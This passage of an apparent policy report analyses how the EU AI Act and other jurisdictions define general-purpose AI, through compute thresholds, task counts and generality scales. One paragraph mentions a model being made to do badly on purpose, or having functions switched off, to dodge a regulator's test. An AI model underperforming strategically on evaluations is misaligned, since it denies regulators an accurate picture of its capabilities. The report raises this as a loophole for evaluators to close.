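For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

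The European Commission applies the formula to several real models without naming them. Three of them show how it works:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |

The largest of the three models, with 3.8 billion parameters, is the only one below the compute threshold, because its developer trained it on far less text. Recital 98's marker of one billion parameters gives the opposite result for two of the models. The largest is above the marker, and the 600-million-parameter model is below it despite meeting the compute threshold. Neither parameter count nor training compute shows which of these two models can do more things.

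Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours at an assumed 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. That comes to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

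Whether a threshold uses the right quantity matters more than uncertainty about cases close to it. Speed limits have that uncertainty too, so it isn't a serious defect.

### How compute and breadth come apart

Compute measures how much computation went into training, not what the model learned, so a model trained with a lot of compute can still be narrow, as the transcription model shows. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, doubts that compute is a sufficient, or even a necessary, criterion for estimating a model's risk. The same doubt applies to using compute to estimate breadth, and three developments have strengthened it.

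The first is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose the large model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the small one has a billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, training the small model takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the large model. Yet the small model may have acquired much of the large one's range, which is what Article 3(63) is about.

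Better training methods have a similar effect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that favours compute thresholds, acknowledges that better algorithms reduce the compute a capable model needs and would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. If a developer can get the same results with a tenth of the compute, a model that used to take 5 × 10²³ FLOP takes 5 × 10²² and is no longer in the category, even though it is just as capable.

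Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone asks a question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that this run-time computation and reinforcement learning have both grown in importance relative to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Reinforcement learning counts towards the EU threshold because it changes a model's parameters, but run-time computation does not count. Yet run-time computation can affect whether a model performs a task "competently". A model that handles a contract badly when it answers at once may do a decent job after several minutes of reasoning, so it can perform more tasks competently with the same training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to computation at run time.

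Regulators also have to rely largely on the figures developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical way to verify those figures or to check whether a developer disclosed every training run.

Compute still has advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, it is a single number, and no evaluator has to choose tasks or pass marks. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it may use benchmarks later. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, already proposes a way to score models directly on capability and generality.

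Most of the expert dispute is about whether compute tracks danger, not whether it tracks breadth. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes some researchers who would avoid compute thresholds and others who would combine them with closer measures of risk. Compute is probably a weaker measure of breadth than of capability. More training tends to make a model better at whatever its data teaches, but whether that is one thing or many depends on the data. The Commission's second condition, on language and images, is meant to make up for this, and it does more than the compute figure to exclude chess and weather models.

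### Modified models and the higher threshold

According to the European Commission, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, in principle, when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only the modification and its data.

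The number of parameters in the formula is the same before and after modification, so only the ratio of tokens matters. Someone adapting a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to become a provider. The Commission admits that few modifications may meet this bar at present.

A hospital could therefore retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro on millions of patient records, turn it into a diagnostic tool, and remain far below the one-third threshold. This spares small firms a burden that would make little sense for them. But a modest amount of well-chosen data can change what a model is good for, contrary to the assumption behind the rule that a large change takes a lot of compute.

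The Act has a second, much higher threshold, which people often confuse with the first. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore that it poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on further duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, but not by pointing to the model's safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These rules concern how capable a model is, and they apply only to models already classified as general-purpose.

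The higher threshold has come under more pressure than the lower one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission had made a review one of its priorities for the year, but in September 2026 *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the figure in force.

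### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most powerful models, covers what it calls frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. That wording is about as vague as Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, and a court would have just as much trouble with it.

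The vagueness matters less in California because the compute threshold almost entirely determines which models the law covers. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the Commission's lower threshold, is so expensive that few companies would do it for a model whose breadth was in doubt. The high threshold makes the law clearer, but it also means the law covers few models. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both release general-purpose models, but according to published estimates, neither had reached California's threshold by July 2026.

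The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but added a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. It did not require a model to handle a wide range of tasks. Unlike the Commission's lower threshold, it addressed distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

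South Korea's AI Basic Act defines generative AI by its outputs, such as text, sound and images. Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea brings models into scope in more ways than most countries do. It uses written descriptions and a capability trigger, lets the authorities designate models, and considers the context of use. Its four definitions refer to scale, training data, advanced performance and impact, but none mentions the ability to perform a variety of tasks. South Korea can therefore regulate powerful models without deciding whether they are general.

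### What twenty jurisdictions wrote down

Schwab and colleagues collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals from the EU and nineteen countries without a frontier developer of their own, including Japan, Brazil, India and the UK. They broke the idea of general-purpose AI into six features, such as the ability to perform a variety of tasks, and checked which features each definition mentioned.

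Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition, for a total of 52. Just over two-thirds of the definitions did not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, and many listed types of content instead. Eighteen mentioned none of the six features because they defined generative AI only by what it produces.

The researchers' rules for including definitions explain part of this result. They counted definitions of generative AI as definitions of a kind of general-purpose AI, and a government that wants to label deepfakes has no reason to mention generality. But even excluding those eighteen, about half of the definitions omit generality. The EU was the only jurisdiction to cover all six features, but this is less significant because the researchers drew the features partly from the EU's AI Act.

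A definition by output is easy to apply because an inspector can see at once whether a model produces images. But it sorts models by the wrong property for regulation by intended use, since a program that only makes passport photos is generative but has an obvious purpose.

The study also found that the most careful definitions were often in the documents with the least legal force. Only five of the twenty binding instruments defined general-purpose AI or something similar, and the other fifteen imposed duties without defining it. Few definitions distinguished the model from the system. Half described a model and only four described a system in the EU's sense, while many used the terms so loosely that it is unclear whether a duty falls on the company that trains a model or the one that builds a product with it.

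### The eight test systems under the EU rules

The eight test systems show where the text of Article 3(63) and the Commission's criterion give different answers. Two of the eight are products, so the table classifies the model inside each.

| System | Text of Article 3(63) | Compute and output criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General-purpose | Meets it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General-purpose | Meets it |
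| Small language model | Doubtful; depends on "competently" | Fails if below 10²³ FLOP |
| Speech transcription model | Not general-purpose | Meets it if above 10²³ FLOP |
| WeatherNext | Not general-purpose | Fails; produces no language or pictures from text |
| Protein or genome model | Disputed | Fails on output, even with enough compute |
| ChatGPT Health | General-purpose model inside | The model inside meets it |
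| UpDoc's diabetes software | Probably a general-purpose model inside | The model inside probably meets it |

We can be confident that the two leading assistants count as general-purpose AI even if OpenAI and Moonshot don't publish their compute, because a model with only 600 million parameters can pass 10²³ FLOP. Kimi K3.1 Pro's open weights don't affect its classification, though they may exempt Moonshot from some documentation requirements if the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission gives weather models as an example of what falls outside the definition, so WeatherNext is also easy to classify.

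The criterion wrongly classifies the transcription model as general-purpose, and the Commission's guidance corrects the error. The correction depends on treating transcription as a single task, even though the model outputs text on every subject people talk about. Yet the Commission regards a model that draws anything a user describes as performing many tasks. It doesn't explain why variety of subject counts for pictures and not for speech.

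The small language model is the opposite case. If its developer used 10²² FLOP and it does most things badly, both tests exclude it, as in one of the Commission's own examples. If the developer distilled it from a much larger model and it writes, translates and summarises well, it could be general-purpose under the text without meeting the criterion. Its developer would then have duties that could not be predicted from the compute figure, and could discover this only by testing the model, with no set score for what counts as general-purpose.

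Biological models are the hardest to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the Commission's lower threshold. ESM3 fails the Commission's output criterion because protein sequences, though written as strings of letters, are hardly language in the Commission's sense of something a model uses to communicate and reason. The paper argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which depends on whether predicting a protein's structure and designing a new protein are distinct tasks or parts of one. A biologist might well call ESM3 general even if a lawyer comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra would probably call it narrow. The Act offers some support for the paper's view, because its criteria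 for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input and output.

The two tests give the same result for the models behind ChatGPT Health and UpDoc, but that result determines little about how the law treats the products. If OpenAI places the model behind ChatGPT Health on the EU market, it has a provider's duties for that model, whether people use it for blood tests or tax returns. If UpDoc sold its software in the EU, the developer of the language model would have the provider's duties for the model, and UpDoc would have whatever duties apply to its system. UpDoc would become a provider of the model only if it retrained the model on an enormous scale.

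## What counts as one task, and how many make a system general?

There is no agreed rule for telling one task from another, so the number of tasks an AI system performs depends on how someone describes them. This is a problem for any law that defines generality by counting tasks. Uuk and colleagues compared the EU governments' 2022 draft with five outside proposals and found that all of them relied on a system doing several different things, whether they called them "functions", "tasks" or "purposes". The EU AI Act's final wording, "wide range of distinct tasks", has the same problem, as does any definition elsewhere that includes what Schwab and colleagues call performing "a variety of tasks".

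### One model described three ways

A large language model and a speech transcription model can each perform one task, about a dozen or thousands:

| Level of description | Large language model | Transcription model |
|---|---|---|
| The basic operation | One task: predicting the next piece of text | One task: turning speech into text |
| The kind of service | About a dozen, such as translating, summarising and coding | About a dozen, such as subtitling films, taking minutes and writing up dictation |
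| The particular job | Thousands, such as summarising a lease or translating a menu | Thousands, such as writing up a murder trial or a chemistry lecture |

All six descriptions are accurate. Both models look narrow in the top row and general in the bottom one. The usual verdict, that only the language model is general, depends on describing the language model by its services and the transcription model by its basic operation. The European Commission's guidelines do roughly this, so their verdict, though it may well be right, doesn't come from counting tasks.

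El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". Calling it "social media" makes the model look very general, but by that standard ordinary encryption software would be even more general.

A more formal rule doesn't help much. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, consider counting two tasks as distinct if the mathematical description of one can't be reduced to that of the other. They object that two theorists may describe the same task differently, that two different descriptions may fit every observation so far, and that many different tasks may share one formal description. They also point out that getting the best score on a whole suite of tests is itself a single task.

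*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of training data for AI agents, shows how much the choice of counting rule can matter. The researchers had 10,240 mathematics and coding tasks and needed to know how many were distinct. When they removed tasks with similar wording, between 5,380 and 9,820 remained, depending on how similar two tasks had to be to count as duplicates. When they instead merged tasks whose model solutions used the same sequence of tools, 6,120 remained.

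Three people then judged 500 pairs of tasks, deciding whether each pair required a materially different skill or pattern of tool use. The rule based on tools agreed with the majority 87.2% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the standard wording rule and 68.0% for treating every task as distinct. The tool rule had an advantage because the question mentioned tools. The researchers' main finding held under every rule, but the choice of rule could change the result of a legal test. If the threshold were 7,000 tasks, a system that could do everything in the pool would be general under some of these rules and narrow under others.

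Burden and colleagues suggest that a regulator can count broad domains and require a few, or count specific problems and require many, and get the same effect. That works if every domain splits into about the same number of problems, but real lists are uneven. Suppose one list has twenty entries for office writing and one for biology, and another list has the reverse. A letter-writing model will score higher than a protein model on the first list and lower on the second. No threshold can correct for that, because the models rank in the opposite order on the second list.

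### The four approaches

Uuk and colleagues examined four ways to decide whether a system is general: how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, how well it adapts to new ones, and whether abilities emerge as developers build larger versions.

To define generality by the quantity of tasks, a regulator needs an official list of tasks and a threshold. Uuk and colleagues discuss a 2022 proposal by Moës to call a system general if one could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of tasks from an EU list, for example ten or more, without substantial modification. Moës offered this only as a temporary definition and preferred a minimum score on an official EU test. The EU had no such list, so Uuk and colleagues looked at existing lists. BIG-bench, for example, has 213 tasks, including finding the legal moves in a chess position, but it covers only language models.

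To judge generality by performance, the regulator needs test results and a pass mark for each task. Requiring a pass excludes systems that can attempt anything but do it badly. Uuk and colleagues think regulators can set satisfactory levels of performance, but they warn that some benchmarks measure the wrong thing and that developers may misrepresent what their systems can do.

To test **adaptability**, an evaluator gives the system a new task, with a description or a few examples, and measures how well it does. A facial recognition system would do poorly if asked to identify birds. By contrast, the makers of the game AI Dungeon customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found prompts that let them use the model's other abilities.

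Some abilities seem to emerge only when a developer makes a model larger or trains it for longer. To test for this, an evaluator needs several versions of the model at different sizes, which usually only the developer has. Uuk and colleagues cite a list of more than 100 such abilities in language models, but they wouldn't treat the fact that no one has observed emergent abilities in a system as proof that it is narrow.

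The result of an emergence test can also depend on the scoring. If a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. If a larger version gets each step right 90% of the time, that figure rises to about 35%. An evaluator who marks only final answers will see this as a new ability, although marking each step would show that an existing ability had improved.

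The table applies the four approaches to the eight test systems, with a threshold of ten tasks for the first two approaches. The entries are judgements based on what each system is built to do, not test scores.

| System | Quantity | Performance | Adaptability | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General | General | General | Probably general |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | General | General | Probably general |
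| Small language model | General | Not general | Doubtful | No verdict |
| Speech transcription model | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Not general | No verdict |
| WeatherNext | Not general | Not general | Not general | No verdict |
| Protein or genome model | Depends on the list | Depends on the list | Only within biology | No verdict |
| ChatGPT Health | General | General | General | Probably general, from the model inside |
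| UpDoc's diabetes software | Not general | Not general | Depends on whether patients can redirect the model | No verdict |

The approaches produce the same classification for the leading assistants, which was never in doubt. They are less useful for the small language model, the transcription model and the protein model, where a regulator would need help. Adaptability works best because a regulator can use it to classify the transcription model clearly without counting subjects or customers.

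Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general if it passes the threshold on any one of the four approaches, although they think the approaches work best together. Under this rule, a poor autocomplete program that fails on performance could still qualify on quantity, because it can attempt many kinds of writing. Counting only the tasks that a system does well would prevent this, and Uuk and colleagues do say that a count must take performance into account. But quantity and performance then become one test, which needs both a task list and pass marks.

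### What has changed since 2023

It has become harder to separate how adaptable a system is from how many tasks it can do. Uuk and colleagues expected that future systems might perform new tasks with little or no adaptation, and today's leading assistants usually need only a plain request. An evaluator testing whether such a model can learn a task will often find that it can already do it.

Instead of using a task list, Burden and colleagues test four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They chose these from a list of fourteen that draws on research into human intelligence, and they accept that another selection might be defensible. They left out physical interaction with the world, so a household robot that could cook, clean and mend clothes would get no direct credit for its movements.

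Before any scoring, Burden and colleagues exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. This is close to an adaptability test, and it would probably exclude WeatherNext and the transcription model. The protein model, ESM3, is harder to classify because instructions don't have to be in words, and its users supply part of a protein for it to complete. Whether they are instructing it to do different tasks depends on what counts as one task.

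Experts also disagree about whether breadth within one science is enough to make a system general. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts AI that performs a wide range of "sufficiently distinct tasks" within a field such as structural biology as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such AI would not qualify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* lists five tasks that ESM3 performs: generating new protein sequences, predicting structures, finding a sequence that fits a given structure, labelling a protein's function, and improving a design step by step. The paper suggests that the Commission could add a test for generality within a specialised field. The test would settle ESM3's status only if it also stated whether five tasks are enough.

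Other researchers have replaced the two categories with degrees. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with five levels of generality. At level four an agent can operate across most domains of human cognitive work, and at level five it can do all such work. The scale distinguishes systems better than two categories do, but applying "most domains" still requires a list of domains, and a legislator would have to choose the level at which duties begin.

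### Purpose, revenue and program calls

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider three other measures of generality and have doubts about all of them. The first is the variety of purposes a system serves, which raises the same problem as "social media" and "translation". A company could also easily make its model look narrow by describing every use as "text processing".

Generality could also be measured by revenue. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a leaked document showed that OpenAI and Microsoft privately regarded a system as general if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. This is a bit like counting uses and weighting each by its commercial value. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the investment company BlackRock's trading system Aladdin and probably Google's advertising algorithms would then be much more general than language models.

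Their figures are loose, since they are for the assets Aladdin managed and Google's total advertising revenue rather than what either system earned. The objection still holds, because one very profitable use can outweigh a thousand that earn little. Revenue also depends on price. A company that gave its model away would make it less general by this measure without changing what the model does, and a company that sold several products together could assign most of the income to another product.

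El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards a third measure, the list of calls that a program accepts. A call is a request that other software can send, such as "translate this text" or "return today's forecast". They treat each call as a task the system offers, so a system that accepts many calls is general. They admit that this isn't fully rigorous, because some calls are broader than others.

Counting the calls a program accepts fails as a measure of generality for a chat window with one text box. The program behind the window may need only one call, "answer this message", so GPT-6.2 Astra would count as specialised, and a mathematics library with separate calls for sines, cosines and square roots would count as more general. Counting the different things people can type into the box would require a rule for telling tasks apart, which the list of calls was supposed to provide.

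El-Mhamdi and colleagues have a partial answer. They call a system specialised if it offers a small number of services that are also "well-specified". "Answer this message" is not well specified, because nobody can write down in advance what a correct answer to every message would be. This condition gives a sensible result for the chat window without relying on the count. Checking whether the maker can state what the system should do with each permitted input seems more promising than counting calls.

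A company could quickly game the count of calls by combining fifty calls into one and letting the customer choose the function with a setting. Wang and colleagues describe a similar response to EU rules on genetically modified crops. The rules applied to plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. They still got genetically altered crops with commercially useful traits, and Wang and colleagues note that the risks may be as great or greater.

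### Could an official list settle the count?

An official list would at least stop each company from choosing its own description. The best-known candidate is O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Its current version has 18,838 task statements, grouped into 2,087 detailed work activities and 332 intermediate ones. A legislator would have to choose a level, and a threshold of ten would mean something very different at each. At the finest level, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks, as Uuk and colleagues noticed. A transcription model might also be counted as performing a separate task for each occupation in which someone types up speech.

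The list changes too. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August release updated 218 occupations, so a regulator who relied on a list like this would need staff to maintain it. Some changes have nothing to do with technology. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that the minimum relevance rating for keeping a task in an occupation rose from 10% to 25%. A revision like that could move a model near a legal threshold into a different category, even if its developer hadn't changed the model.

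O*NET is also designed to describe paid human work, so it need not cover comforting a friend or helping a child with homework, both common uses of chatbots. An EU list could add these, but someone would then have to decide how finely to divide them into tasks.

A published list is easy to game because the developer knows what it contains. If the law counts tasks by product, a company could sell one model as several products that each perform nine tasks. It could also switch functions off before the assessment and restore them afterwards, or make the model do badly on purpose. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, treat strategic underperformance on benchmarks as something a regulator's test has to prevent. Surprise tasks would help, but they would remove some of the certainty that made a fixed list attractive.

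### Separating tasks by skill

Another rule would treat two activities as one task if learning the first also makes a system better at the second. This works well for transcription. A model that has learned to transcribe lectures will usually be better at transcribing meetings, so the two are one task with different subjects. Translating French and forecasting hurricanes would remain separate tasks.

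The rule can penalise narrow models and favour general ones. A general model is useful largely because what it learns from one kind of material helps with others. If training on code improves its legal reasoning, the rule counts coding and legal reasoning as one task. The better a model transfers its skills, the fewer tasks the rule counts, and a perfectly general model would be counted as performing only one.

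A regulator could avoid this by measuring transfer in people or in a fixed reference model, then applying the same divisions to every system. It would still have to decide how much transfer is enough to count two things as one task. Stein's paradox, a statistical result that El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention, complicates that decision. When someone estimates three or more quantities, combining the data can reduce the total expected error even if the quantities are unrelated. So a small gain from learning things together isn't good evidence that they are the same task.

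This rule is harder to game than a list, but the developer of a closed model would run the experiments itself. It could choose training data that made skills appear to transfer widely and then report a small number of tasks. To check the result, an outside evaluator would need access to the training process or would have to repeat the experiment on a reference model.

### Separating tasks by law

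A regulator could also count two uses as different tasks if different laws govern them. Wang and colleagues don't propose this method, but they give it some support by pointing out that copyright, defamation and weapons security each have their own legal doctrines and experts, and that a general model can raise problems in all of them. Lawyers already know many of these boundaries, which exist because legislators thought the uses needed different treatment.

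GPT-6.2 Astra would clearly be general under this rule, since people can use it for hiring, lending, medical questions and much else. UpDoc's software, which serves one medical purpose, would be narrow. But the transcription model might count as general, because court records, medical notes and recorded phone calls can fall under different rules. A model that wrote poems, jokes, speeches and bedtime stories might count as performing very few tasks, because hardly any law distinguishes between them.

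The count would also vary by country. Since England and Australia classify AI scribes differently, the same model could perform one more legally distinct task in London than in Sydney. A new statute could also make a model count as more general even if the model itself hadn't changed.

Because the rule is based on uses, a company trying to avoid it would probably change its terms of service rather than its software's design. It could prohibit hiring, lending and medical advice, and claim that only the remaining uses count, even as customers continued the prohibited ones. A regulator could respond by counting what people actually do with the model, but only if the developer has usage records.

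## Can generality be measured on a scale?

Researchers have several ways to measure generality, one of which doesn't require counting tasks. These scales should easily separate a leading assistant from a hurricane model. They are less dependable for the systems in between, because a score can change with the choice of problems, how difficulty is measured and how consistently a model has to succeed. Few published scores cover the models people use in late 2026.

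### Success plotted against difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) plot how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty, using a pool of problems whose difficulty is known. By their definition, a system is fully general only if it "covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty", so its success rate stays at 100% up to some point and then drops to zero. A specialist fails some easy problems and solves some hard ones, so its successes are spread along the difficulty scale.

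The metric separates capability (how much a system can do) from generality (how evenly it does it). If ψ(h) is the share of problems of difficulty h that the system solves, the definitions are:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve.
- Moment: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, the same area with each success weighted by its difficulty.
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality: Γ = 1 / S.

The formula for spread compares the system with a perfect step. If the system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond, M equals Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If the system's successes move towards harder problems while the area stays the same, M rises and it counts as less general.

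Suppose a test has problems of every difficulty from 0 to 10. At each level, half are arithmetic puzzles and half are word puzzles. System A solves both kinds, but only up to a moderate difficulty. System B solves every arithmetic puzzle and no word puzzles.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at difficulty 0 to 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Success at difficulty 4 to 6 | 50% | 50% |
| Success at difficulty 6 to 10 | 0% | 50% |
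| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability Ψ | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Moment M | 8 + 5 = 13 | 25 |
| Spread S | √(26 − 25) = 1 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality Γ | 1 | 0.2 |

The two systems have the same average and the same capability, but A is five times as general. B's failures on easy problems were enough to show that it is a specialist, so the evaluator never had to decide whether arithmetic and word puzzles are different tasks. To compare tests with different ranges of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also convert generality to a scale from −1 to +1. B would score 0 because its success doesn't depend on difficulty, and A would score close to +1.

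A very general system can still be weak. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which presents an earlier form of the metric, compares a system that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. Both are infinitely general by that metric. A small language model that did every simple task well and nothing harder would be as general as GPT-6.2 Astra, so a law based on this metric would probably also need to set a minimum capability.

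Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found real systems like B when they compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, in which the solver supplies missing letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but missed simpler ones that followed other patterns. Both performed very well overall but were less general than most of the people.

### Which problems, and how hard are they?

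The metric depends on which tasks are in the pool. If the evaluator removes the word puzzles from the example, System B solves every remaining task. Its capability doubles to 10, its spread falls to zero and its generality becomes infinite, although the system has not changed.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025), which builds on the 2021 work, says that measures of this kind are unaffected by relabelling tasks and stable when the distribution of tasks shifts. Giving arithmetic ten different names indeed doesn't change the curve, but the claim about stability fails for System B. A regulator who used the metric wouldn't have to settle where one task ends and the next begins, but would still have to justify the mix of problems.

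The results also depend on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. They first rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On that measure, the most capable program was a neural network, and more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). They then rated difficulty by how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. On this second measure, the most capable program was a simple statistical formula, the correlation was slightly positive, and a different program was the most general.

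A legislature could answer this objection by fixing one pool and one difficulty measure in advance. Every developer would then face the same test, which is most of what legal certainty requires. But fixing a measure wouldn't show that it was right, and a developer whose model scored just above the threshold could point to a respectable alternative that put it below.

### Google DeepMind's grid and what followed

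Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework also separated breadth from performance. It graded performance in several steps, rising to "superhuman", but classed breadth only as narrow or general, so it gave little help in deciding where narrow ends.

A follow-up paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the columns with ten cognitive faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes that evaluators test a system on each faculty, give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what percentage of those people the system outperforms. This produces a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

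Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They say good tests are largely missing for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), and that many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives profiles of real systems on its own eight dimensions. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates. The systems differed in overall level, but their profiles had broadly the same shape, with language and factual memory among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest. If that holds more widely, leading models differ mainly in capability and hardly at all in breadth. That would suit a legal category based on generality, because these models would all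 fall on the same side of its boundary.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure breadth with a single number. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems out of 100, with ten points for each of ten domains. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results.

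| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for these two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, also took its figures from their table. There seems to be no published ten-domain score for any 2026 model. Capability scores for newer models are easier to find. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162 on its capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4, but the index doesn't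 measure breadth.

An average can hide a serious gap. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system with 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory still gets nine points for its speed, and asks whether a system that can't retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable.

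The objection matters less to a lawmaker than to someone trying to recognise human-level intelligence. People use GPT-5 for a very wide range of work even though it scored zero for storing memories. A rule that required some ability in every domain would have classified it as narrow, so the average is probably the better guide for lawmakers.

The fixed list has a legal advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits competing definitions, notes that the ten domains were specified before anyone saw the test results, so a system can't pass by doing well on a favourable selection of domains. But the definition doesn't say whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it, and a regulator would have to settle that before testing anything.

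### Predicting success on new tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) first rates problems using eighteen written rubrics. The rubrics describe how much a problem demands of abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal expression, or of knowledge in fields such as natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), the language model GPT-4o reads each problem and rates it from 0 to 5 on every rubric. Evaluators then run an AI system on the rated problems to find the level of demand it can handle.

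These ratings can also predict whether a system will solve a problem it has never seen. Suppose rewriting a hospital letter in plain English requires level 3 in verbal comprehension and level 3 in applied science. A system at level 4 in both will probably manage it, while one at level 1 in applied science probably won't. The 2025 paper reports high predictive power even for new tasks and benchmarks.

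This would be useful to a regulator, who can't test every job a general model might do. The legal test could be the number of scales on which a system reaches, say, level 3. Someone would still have to choose the scales, as Burden and colleagues did in selecting four abilities. Developers might also object if a rival's language model rated the problems. But the rubrics are in ordinary language, so people could check a sample of the ratings, and a regulator could repeat them with a different model.

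### Right once or right every time

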